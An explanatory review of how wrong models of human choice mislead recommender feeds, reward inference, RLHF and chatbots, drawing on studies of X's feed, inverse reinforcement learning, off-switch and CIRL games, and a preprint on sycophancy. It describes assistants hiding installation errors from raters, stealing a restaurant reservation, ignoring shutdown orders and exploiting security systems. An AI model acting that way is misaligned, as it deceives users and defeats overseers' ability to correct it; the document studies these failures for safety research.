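Researchers have to ask people whether a real feed gives them what they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in a single shuffled list and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

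The differences below compare the engagement-based feed with the chronological one, in standard deviations of each outcome in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
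| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking selected, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. For political posts, they preferred the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. One would expect these results if people engage with political posts they don't want to see, although the results don't show why they engage.

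Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by what that person said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it removed posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People may want a one-sided feed on reflection as well as on impulse, so following their stated wants has its own drawbacks.

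*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specific reason why engagement misleads. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the values each person professed, such as caring or tradition, with the values a language model had identified in posts. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that X's ranking amplified, the average was −0.15, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

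People mainly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with theirs. People often reply to object. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a ranking system that counts objections as interest could show people more of what they object to, and get more objections. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation but didn't test it causally. They also had little data on individual engagement, with 961 labelled events from 149 people.

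Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms rank content using predictions of users' survey answers as well as clicks. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because survey answers are scarce.

### Experiments on political views

A feed can show people posts they don't want without changing what they think. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* describes a study of the 2020 US election in which researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's ranking algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a related result that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps two weeks to three months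 after that experiment began. They also cite audits of YouTube which found that people often reach extreme channels through outside links and subscriptions, so the recommender may not have led them there.

More recent evidence complicates this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. There were nearly 5,000 participants, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Because some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, the experiment could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

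*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching the algorithm on increased users' engagement and moved their opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and the experiment detected no effect on which party people identified with.

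The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused. This makes the null results from Meta's platforms weaker evidence that ranking has no effect on views, though the studies also covered different platforms and years.

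These experiments show that a feed can change the political views of the people it learns from, at least on current issues. Such a change is not in itself a harm, and the experiments don't show that users regretted it.

### Has a real feed reached a rest point?

None of these field studies follows a ranking system through repeated retraining, so none can show that its learning has settled. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that they compared feeds at one point in time, so the gap they found could have been growing, shrinking or stable. About twenty months later, Epstein and colleagues also found a mismatch on the same platform, but they measured professed values instead of wanted posts, so the two results don't form a trend.

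Gauthier and colleagues found the lasting effect in users' lists of followed accounts. The data are endogenous because these lists affect what users later see and respond to, even in a chronological feed. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, since past recommendations have already influenced it. But the lists can stay the same while the ranking system keeps changing.

Kleinberg and colleagues have so far shown the rest point only in theory, in a model that assumes the platform looks only at session length. X could run an experiment to test whether something similar happens there. It would stop counting replies as a sign of interest for a random group of users, and retrain the rankings separately for this group and a comparison group. If misread replies sustain the mismatch with users' values, the mismatch should shrink in the first group over several rounds of retraining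 and persist in the second.

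## Assistants that infer goals from a wrong account of human choice

An assistant that acts on someone's behalf needs a theory of why that person chooses as they do, because it has to make decisions it has never observed them make. A recommender can rank posts by predicted clicks without such a theory. Estimating what a person wants from their choices, ratings or corrections is called reward inference. When the evidence is ordinary behaviour, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning, because it looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour instead of looking for behaviour that earns a given reward, as reinforcement learning does.

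The standard theory of choice, called Boltzmann or noisy rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often, by a fixed formula. If option a is worth R(a) to a person, they choose it with probability

P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(a′)),

where the sum covers all the available options. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1 they choose the better of two options 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. The learner looks for the values of R that make the observed choices most likely.

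The formula allows only for random mistakes. Real mistakes are often systematic, because people put things off or act on false beliefs. The learner's model class contains many possible goals but only one way of pursuing them, so the learner treats any habit the formula omits as evidence of what the person wants.

### How a habit turns into a goal

Steinhardt and Evans give examples in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. If someone goes to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes people have full information concludes that they wanted a walk, not a drink. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner may conclude that they meant to keep resetting them.

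Their longest example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. Suppose, for illustration, that the finished paper is worth 2.5 to her, that the effort of writing it has a value of −1, and that the benefit arrives a day after the work. She discounts the future steeply, dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today then looks worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow looks worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so every day she plans to start tomorrow. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone the work, and she writes the paper because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not writing it.

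Suppose the learner considers two possible values for the paper, 2.5 and 0.5. It uses the formula with β = 1 and treats each day as a separate choice between working, which is worth the paper's value minus 1, and waiting, which is worth 0. Under this formula, someone who valued the paper at 2.5 would wait on 18% of days, and someone who valued it at 0.5 would wait on 62%. Each day of waiting therefore multiplies the odds that the value is 0.5 rather than 2.5 by about 3.4. If the odds start even, they reach roughly 1,600 to 1 after six days and 18,000 to 1 after eight. When Alice finally does the work, they fall only to about 8,500 to 1. An assistant with this belief might advise her to drop a paper that is worth more than twice the effort it takes her.

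Alice behaves the same way whatever the learner believes. More data from her make the learner more confident in its error, because each further paper she writes like this multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion by another 8,500.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the learner also had to estimate how erratic Alice was. After six days it was very confident that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of the paper's value to her returned to roughly its starting point, because its model had no systematic biases and could explain her behaviour only by treating her as very erratic. It had dropped its false conclusion but learned almost nothing about her. Another learner, which allowed for steep discounting, never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

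The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of a person's bias harms a learner's inferences more than the bias itself does. When the learner had the correct model of a simulated person's bias, the accuracy of its inferences varied somewhat from one bias to another, but accuracy fell by far more than that when it assumed everyone was noisily rational. In one case, a walker who plans only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond that range. The learner assumes the walker has seen both and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse.

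### Good predictions from the wrong goal

A learner of this kind favours whichever goal best predicts behaviour, even if that goal is false. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve something important on the hundredth. A learner that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. One that accounts for the plan could be right every day, but if it wrongly predicted a day off in every fifty, it would make two errors and fit the behaviour worse than the first learner. If a short cut appeared, the first learner would predict that the person ignores it and carries on with the boring tasks.

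Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that real behaviour is richer than this, and that the way someone studies reveals what they are studying for. But they point to language modelling, where simple models that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models that included it, so a theory can have the right mechanism and still predict less accurately.

Better prediction doesn't always solve the problem. One example is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict his choices accurately across a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. No number of observed choices can show which theory is right, but an assistant that believed Bob valued smoking might start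 offering him cigarettes.

Adding the truth to the model class has limited benefits, because if the class contains every combination of goals and biases, a goal with one bias can produce the same behaviour as a different goal with another. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't recover both goals and biases from behaviour without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to come from a source other than the behaviour, such as psychology. Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible assumption, that choices people make after long reflection are a better guide to their values than other choices.

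### How much damage a small error can do

No one expects a model of human behaviour to be perfect, so a more practical concern is whether an assistant with a nearly right model will infer nearly right goals. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between how the person actually chooses and how the model predicts someone with the same goals would choose.

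The discouraging theorem applies whenever the actions are continuous. For any assumed model, any dataset and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation and for every goal. This person's most likely actions are exactly the ones in the dataset, yet the learner gets their goal badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

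In their illustration, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees a single choice close to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but this person is a billion times as likely to pick from a tiny interval around that number as they would be under the model. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick from it only about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence from the model is about 0.01.

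Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to occur exactly where the data are. The example also depends on having very little data. A value of θ near 0 fits this person's overall behaviour with a divergence of about 0.01, against 0.17 for a value near 1, so a longer record would move the estimate back towards the truth. A longer record would help less in Alice's case, because all her choices lean the same way.

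The encouraging theorem limits the error on average:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average divergence,

where the second average covers the situations the person actually meets. The condition is that both the true and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in θ. In other words, the logarithm of each action's probability, seen as a function of θ, must have a single peak and curve downwards everywhere by at least c. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Many natural biases satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't, in which going up is the best move for θ below 4 and above 6 but not in between.

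For example, suppose a person tries to land a craft at a point θ but on average lands 0.2 to the left of it, with normally distributed scatter of variance 1. The learner's model includes the scatter but not the leftward bias. Here c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, so the squared error can be at most 0.04, and the error at most 0.2. The learner's error is exactly 0.2, however many landings it watches. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a small mistake in the model causes no more than a small error in the inferred goal.

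The guarantee can be too loose to use for particular biases. For people with false beliefs about the consequences of their actions, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a constant times the error in those beliefs. In their grid-based navigation task, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the constant is 75,000.

Their experiments gave much better results than this. They simulated people who overestimated their control, were short-sighted or were still learning the task, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred goal. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these people, its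 estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This is good evidence that a better model gradually improves the inferred goal when the goal is a single unknown number. Human values have many more dimensions, and the theory also assumes that the behaviour is consistent with only one goal.

### Which errors are harmless

Some errors in the model of choice do no harm. If the learner assumes β = 1 when the person's true β is 2, it overstates every difference in value by a factor of two, but the ranking of options and the best decision stay the same. An error about patience can change the decision. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, and is therefore indifferent between a reward worth 1 today and one worth 4 in two days. A learner that assumes a loss of only 10% a day concludes that the later reward is worth 1.23. If it then has to choose for the person between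 that reward and one worth 2, both available immediately, it picks the one worth 2, and the person gets half of what they could have had. Observing more choices of this kind would only make the learner more confident in the figure of 1.23.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies such errors in general. It covers people who choose optimally, by the Boltzmann formula, or by a related rule that keeps behaviour as random as the goal allows. It concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), looks for necessary and sufficient conditions for each model to tolerate an error, so that designers would know how much misspecification they have to remove.

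This result is compatible with what Hong and colleagues found, although the two seem opposed. Their reassuring bound holds under log-concavity and a unique goal, and a designer rarely knows whether real people meet those conditions. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound where its conditions fail could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

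Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. Raters compare two outputs, and the learner applies the choice formula to the pair:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [G(A) − G(B)])),

where G is the total value of everything the assistant did. If raters see everything and choose in this way, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is all the learner needs to find the best behaviour.

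Raters often don't see everything an assistant does. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

Lang and colleagues analyse what happens when raters see only part of what an assistant did but the learner assumes they saw all of it. In their model, raters form a belief about what probably happened and compare outputs by their expected value under that belief. The learner therefore infers how good each output looks to the raters rather than how good it is, and trains the assistant to make its outputs look as good as possible.

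In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure is hidden and worth −6. Raters read only the log. Success appears in the log either way, but if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried or failed and hid it. The table gives average values for two settings. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, raters suspect a hidden failure with probability 0.5. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and raters suspect a hidden failure with probability 0.9.

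| After installing the drivers | True value, first setting | Value to raters, first setting | True value, second setting | Value to raters, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the assistant should show its errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them because raters think there is only a 1/2 chance that a silent log means it never tried. RLHF stops rewarding hidden errors only when raters put that chance above 5/6. In the second setting, the installation is hopeless and the assistant should stop. But stopping looks suspicious, so RLHF trains it to attempt the installation and fail visibly.

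Lang and colleagues name these two failures, and define both by comparison with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the assistant's results by more on average than they would under the reference policy, and that its results look better to them.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate its results by less than they would under the reference policy, but that its true results are worse.

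Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

value to raters = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so either the overestimate must rise or the underestimate must fall. The theorem doesn't limit how much true value the user loses.

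The data count as fixed here too. The comparisons can cover every possible sequence of events, and the raters' suspicions don't change with the assistant's behaviour, so more comparisons only make the learned reward match appearances more exactly. Real raters might learn, though. If users kept discovering that CUDA was missing after a silent log, their suspicion would rise above 5/6, and retraining in the first setting would favour showing errors. Silent logs would then disappear, along with any evidence that could make raters trusting again. The honest policy would be a rest point, but the assistant would reach it only if someone found the hidden failures.

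A correct model of what raters see helps, though not always. Lang and colleagues tested two settings of the CUDA example and two of a similar one. In the similar example, raters dislike long logs, and the assistant either skips an installation they assume succeeded or produces a long log to prove that it did the work. Standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four settings. A version that was given a correct model of what the simulated raters saw and believed chose the best behaviour in three, but still hid errors in the first CUDA setting in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the raters' choices determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward that puts a huge value on success with error messages hidden fits those choices perfectly. The second CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues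 attribute the correct choice there to luck.

They also prove that without such ambiguity, small errors about the raters' beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred value. But those beliefs are hard to determine, since they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex task.

A capable assistant might know that users don't want hidden errors or stolen reservations. Dragan accepts this but argues that the problem remains, because training rewards what the feedback favours, regardless of what the assistant knows. The training procedure contains the wrong account of human choice, and the assistant may have a better one that training never uses. She considers asking the assistant what people want a promising alternative, but she found that a model could reverse its answer to a moral question when she only removed the request for an explanation.

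### When an assistant stops deferring

People can limit the harm from a wrong goal if the assistant lets them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that an assistant will have a reason to let them if it knows that its estimate of their goals may be wrong. Suppose an action would either help the user by 1 or harm them by 2, and the assistant puts the chance of harm at 20%. Acting without asking is worth 0.4 on average, while letting the user decide is worth 0.8 if the user blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

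This reason gets weaker as the assistant becomes more certain. If the user is wrong 1% of the time, the assistant expects to do better by ignoring them once it estimates the chance of harm at below about 0.5%. This is mostly harmless if the assistant's model is correct, because it then knows what the user wants. But a wrong model class also leads to certainty. The learner that watched Alice put off her paper had reached odds of 1,600 to 1 after six days, so if she then insisted that the paper mattered, it could dismiss her objection as a mistake.

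*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the incentive can be missing from the start. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. In Carey's game, the person's goal depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error in the assistant's reward formula.

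| | Risky action, θ = 0 | Risky action, θ = 1 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Value under the faulty formula | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty assistant prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so it takes that action even if it learns θ perfectly from the person's orders. A faulty formula and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person's average outcome is negative, whatever orders they give.

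Adding an off switch that the assistant may choose to obey doesn't help, because a faulty assistant expects 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it continues. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any assistant that does something else. That yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the formula is right and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9.

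The hard-coded switch works only in states where the person can use it. If the faulty assistant can take a route that avoids those states, it does, and the loss returns. The data then depend on the assistant's actions, because its route ensures that it never receives the order to shut down. Carey tried to fix this by changing the reward. A large bonus for shutting down makes even a sound assistant switch itself off, so the person gains nothing. Giving the assistant the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour lowers its reward, but fails if the detour brings even a trivial benefit.

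Earlier theorems showed that an assistant does no harm on average by departing from a person's orders. Carey points out that these theorems assume the assistant's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. If its formula or prior is faulty, those beliefs are wrong and will never become correct. Testing how well the assistant predicts the person may also miss the fault. If its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the assistant can predict every order perfectly and still carry out the bad action each time.

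In reply, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* accepts that misspecification is a real problem but notes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. Carey's game does build in a gross programming error, and its figures don't measure how common such errors are. But the post also finds that, even without a programming error, the off-switch argument has weak points, because deference depends on the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking them takes little time or effort. With more than one round, for instance, an assistant that lets someone switch it off gives up all its later chances to learn and to help.

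The disagreement is mainly about how much has to be right for the switch to work. An assistant that defers because it is uncertain needs a sound prior, reward formula and way of telling actions apart. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify, and on an assistant that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. He leaves open how to design such an assistant.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no agent maximising a single reward total can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across environments where it could be shut down or tamper with its own reward. It proposes keeping several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. A sign error in the task reward could then no longer outweigh a shutdown order, but the designers would still have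 to specify the safety rewards correctly.

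## A chatbot model that cannot tell agreement from honesty

*Epistemic Traps*, a January 2026 preprint by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and ShanghaiTech University, examines a chatbot that has a wrong model of its users. This differs from the case where RLHF misreads raters who see only part of what an assistant did, because there the wrong model is in the training procedure. The paper treats the chatbot as an agent that learns from feedback which answers users approve of, and that wrongly assumes agreement and honesty are opposites. It argues that this mistake can make sycophancy persist even when users approve of honesty more often. It concludes that designers should work on what a chatbot is able to believe as well as how they reward it.

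### One number for two approval rates

Suppose a user states a false belief, such as that the earth is flat. The chatbot can give a sycophantic answer by agreeing or an honest one by correcting the user. Users approve of sycophantic answers with probability p_S and of honest answers with probability p_H. The chatbot's only objective is approval, so its best choice is the answer with the higher approval probability.

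The chatbot isn't given the two rates, and in all of its hypotheses they add up to one. Each hypothesis says that users approve of agreement with some probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. None of them describes users who usually approve of both kinds of answer, or who usually approve of neither.

Under this assumption, an approved sycophantic answer and a rejected honest answer are the same evidence, because each has probability θ. The other two outcomes each have probability 1 − θ. Let σ be the share of the chatbot's answers that are sycophantic, and let m be the share of all its answers that count in favour of agreement:

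m = σ · p_S + (1 − σ)(1 − p_H).

Apart from a constant, the KL divergence is −m · log θ − (1 − m) · log(1 − θ). Its derivative is zero at θ = m, so the chatbot's learned belief is m. It gives sycophantic answers if m is above 0.5 and honest ones if m is below 0.5.

Suppose p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8, so users approve of honest answers more often than sycophantic ones. The learned belief θ is then 0.2 + 0.4σ, which is above 0.5 when σ is above 0.75. A chatbot whose past answers were more than 75% sycophantic therefore gives another sycophantic answer. The sycophantic share rises towards 100%, and θ settles at 0.6. The chatbot then predicts that users will approve of 40% of honest answers, half the true rate, and it never gives the honest answers that could correct this error. If the sycophantic share starts below 75%, the chatbot moves towards complete honesty instead, and θ settles at 0.2.

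A chatbot with no history can come to favour either answer. Suppose it starts with all values of θ equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule and tosses a coin when the two answers look equally good. Its choice then depends on a single tally that rises by one for each piece of evidence for agreement and falls by one for each piece against.

- When the tally is positive, the chatbot gives sycophantic answers, and the tally rises 60% of the time. A tally of 1 has a one-third chance of never returning to zero.
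- When the tally is negative, the chatbot gives honest answers, and the tally falls 80% of the time. A tally of −1 has a three-quarters chance of never returning to zero.
- When the tally is zero, it goes to 1 with probability 0.4 and to −1 with probability 0.6.

The odds of ending up sycophantic are therefore 0.4 × 1/3 to 0.6 × 3/4, a probability of 8/35, or about 23%.

### The four regions

A chatbot that gives only sycophantic answers learns that θ = p_S, so it keeps giving them if p_S is above 0.5. One that gives only honest answers learns that θ = 1 − p_H, so it keeps giving those if p_H is above 0.5. These two conditions divide the possible values of p_S and p_H into four regions. For each region, the table compares this chatbot's behaviour with that of a chatbot that knows both rates.

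| Approval rates | Chatbot that assumes they sum to one | Chatbot that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| p_S above 0.5, p_H below | Only sycophancy persists | Sycophancy |
| p_H above 0.5, p_S below | Only honesty persists | Honesty |
| Both above 0.5 | Either can persist | Whichever earns more approval |
| Both below 0.5 | It keeps switching | Whichever earns more approval |

In the last region, a long run of either kind of answer makes the other look better. *Epistemic Traps* calls this a two-step cycle, but a Bayesian chatbot that remembers all its feedback wouldn't alternate regularly. It would keep switching between the two kinds of answer while the share of each settled, as with the seller's two prices. With p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, for example, the share of sycophantic answers converges to 25%.

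At that mix, the chatbot expects users to approve of half its answers, but they approve of only 35%. The mix is therefore not a self-confirming equilibrium, although it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) also distinguishes between the two. The lasting sycophancy at rates of 0.6 and 0.8 is both kinds of equilibrium, because the chatbot correctly expects 60% approval for the only answer it gives.

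The paper applies the same mathematics to hallucination, with a fluent but false answer in place of the sycophantic one and a truthful answer in place of the honest one. It also extends the result to many kinds of prompt, treating each kind as a separate learning problem. A chatbot is then free of sycophancy only if every kind of prompt falls in the region where only honesty persists. Real chatbots presumably apply what they learn from one kind of prompt to others, which the extension leaves out.

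### How much the wrong model explains

People have summarised the preprint, but apparently no one has published a reply, so its claims have had little outside scrutiny. Its main claim depends heavily on the assumption that the two rates sum to one.

If users approve of agreement more often than honesty, the assumption isn't needed to explain sycophancy. A chatbot that knew both approval rates would still be sycophantic, because its objective is approval. *Epistemic Traps* motivates its model with this case, noting that people's ratings often favour agreement. If they do, the harm comes from a wrong objective, and adding the true model to the chatbot's model class wouldn't remove it.

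Correcting the false assumption could even make things worse. If the rates are reversed, so that p_S = 0.8 and p_H = 0.6, the sum-to-one chatbot has a 23% chance of settling on honesty, while a chatbot that knew the rates would always be sycophantic. The model is symmetric, so across all possible pairs of rates the false assumption raises the chance of honesty as often as it lowers it. It can cause sycophancy only when honesty earns more approval than sycophancy and both rates are on the same side of 0.5. A quarter of all possible pairs meet these conditions, and we would need evidence about real users to know whether their rates do.

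The comparison with a correct model is also uneven, because the paper's correctly specified agent knows the approval rates from the start. A chatbot that considered every pair of rates but had to learn them could get stuck as well. Suppose it starts with all pairs equally likely and always gives the answer that looks better. If the true rates are 0.6 for sycophantic answers and 0.8 for honest ones, it has a 50% chance of starting with a sycophantic answer, which the user approves of with probability 0.6. After that approval, there is a one-third chance that approvals stay ahead of rejections forever. So this chatbot has at least a 10% chance of never giving an honest answer, even though the true rates are among those it considers.

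The two chatbots would respond differently to occasional experiments. If each gave an honest answer 5% of the time whatever it believed, the chatbot with separate rates would learn that honesty earns 80% approval and switch to honest answers. The sum-to-one chatbot would combine all its feedback into a belief of 0.58 and stay sycophantic. It would switch only if it gave honest answers more than 25% of the time. This resistance to experiments is the part of the harm that only the wrong model explains, and it resembles the airline's failure to learn from a few flights without discount tickets.

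The paper's definition of safety has the same problem. It calls an AI system safe if none of its Berk–Nash rationalizable actions, the ones that data from persisting actions can justify, is unsafe. By this definition, the chatbot with separate rates is unsafe whenever users approve of any sycophantic answers, because feedback on those answers alone is compatible with every belief about honest ones, including the belief that nobody approves of honest answers. The sum-to-one chatbot counts as safe when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5, because its false assumption leads it to conclude, correctly in this case, from the low approval of sycophantic answers that honest ones must do better.

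The two probabilities naturally sum to one if raters see a sycophantic and an honest answer side by side and pick one, since a 60% chance that they pick the first means a 40% chance that they pick the second. RLHF often uses such comparisons. The chatbot's assumption is then true, so its learned belief equals p_S whatever it has done before, and there is no trap. The trap can arise only when users rate answers one at a time and the chatbot interprets their ratings as if they had compared two.

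The boundary at 0.5 is likewise just half of the assumed total. If the chatbot assumed that the rates sum to 1.3 and gave only sycophantic answers, it would continue to do so only if p_S were above 0.65. At rates of 0.6 and 0.8, it would give up sycophancy, even though its assumption would still be false because the rates sum to 1.4.

### Deception and the range of risks an agent can believe in

*Epistemic Traps* has a separate model for deception that carries a risk of detection. The agent knows the payoffs but not the risk, and it can only believe that the risk lies within a certain range. In the version used for the experiments, exploiting a security system yields 100 if nobody notices and −100 if the agent is caught, while an honest report always yields 10. If the risk is r, exploiting yields 100 − 200r on average, which equals 10 at a risk of 0.45. The agent exploits the system if it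 believes the risk is below this critical value and reports honestly if it believes the risk is higher.

An agent that exploits the system sees how often it is caught, and its belief moves to the value in its range that is closest to the true risk. An agent that never exploits it gets no evidence about the risk. Suppose the true risk is 0.9. What the agent does in the long run then depends on its range:

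- If the range is 0 to 0.1, the agent always exploits the system. It believes that the risk is 0.1 and expects 80 each time, but it loses 80 on average.
- If the range is 0.9 to 1, the agent is always honest.
- If the range is 0.1 to 0.6, honesty can persist. Continual exploitation can't, because it would teach the agent that the risk is at least 0.6.

The true risk makes no difference for the narrow ranges. An agent that can only believe the risk is above 0.9 would stay honest even if nobody ever got caught. The true risk does matter for the wide range, where exploitation could persist too if the true risk were below 0.45.

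The paper calls the wide-range agent's honesty brittle. Once that agent stops exploiting the system, it gets no more data. Exploitation stays rationalizable because the definition allows the agent to forget what it learned, so an optimistic belief would again fit what it sees. But a Bayesian agent with a full memory would eventually stop exploiting the system, just as the seller whose ranges include the true demand line eventually stops charging 10.

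The paper also claims that deception depends on the agent's beliefs rather than on the size of the penalty. Its own formula doesn't support this in general, because the critical risk depends on the payoffs. If the penalty were more than 800 instead of 100, even an agent that can't believe the risk is above 0.1 would stop deceiving once it had been caught often enough.

### What the experiments measured

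The researchers tested both models on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They ran over 30,000 trials with 1.5 million interactions in total. They didn't retrain the language models between answers. At each step, the prompt listed the language model's ten most recent answers and their scores, and the researchers treated this record as the agent's belief.

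In the sycophancy experiment, each model answered users who held false beliefs. It could choose only "AGREE" or "CORRECT", and was told to maximise a user satisfaction score. The score was 1 with probability p_S or p_H, depending on the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried a 10 by 10 grid of approval rates, with 10 runs of 50 steps at each point and a different random seed for each run. Over the last ten steps of each run, they measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched between answers.

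The results had the same pattern as the four regions. When the honesty rate was above 0.5 and the sycophancy rate was below it, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. When honesty was below 0.5 and sycophancy was above it, the models agreed nearly all the time. Results varied much more when both rates were high or both were low, and switching was most common when both were low.

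This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the researchers neither gave the models the belief that the rates sum to one nor checked whether they had it. They assumed training had already taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. Rules that involve no such belief could produce a similar map, and *Epistemic Traps* doesn't consider these alternatives. The figures below come from arithmetic, not from tests of the six models.

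One such rule is to repeat an answer users approved of and switch after a rejection. In the long run, an agent that follows this rule gives sycophantic answers a fraction (1 − p_H)/(2 − p_S − p_H) of the time.

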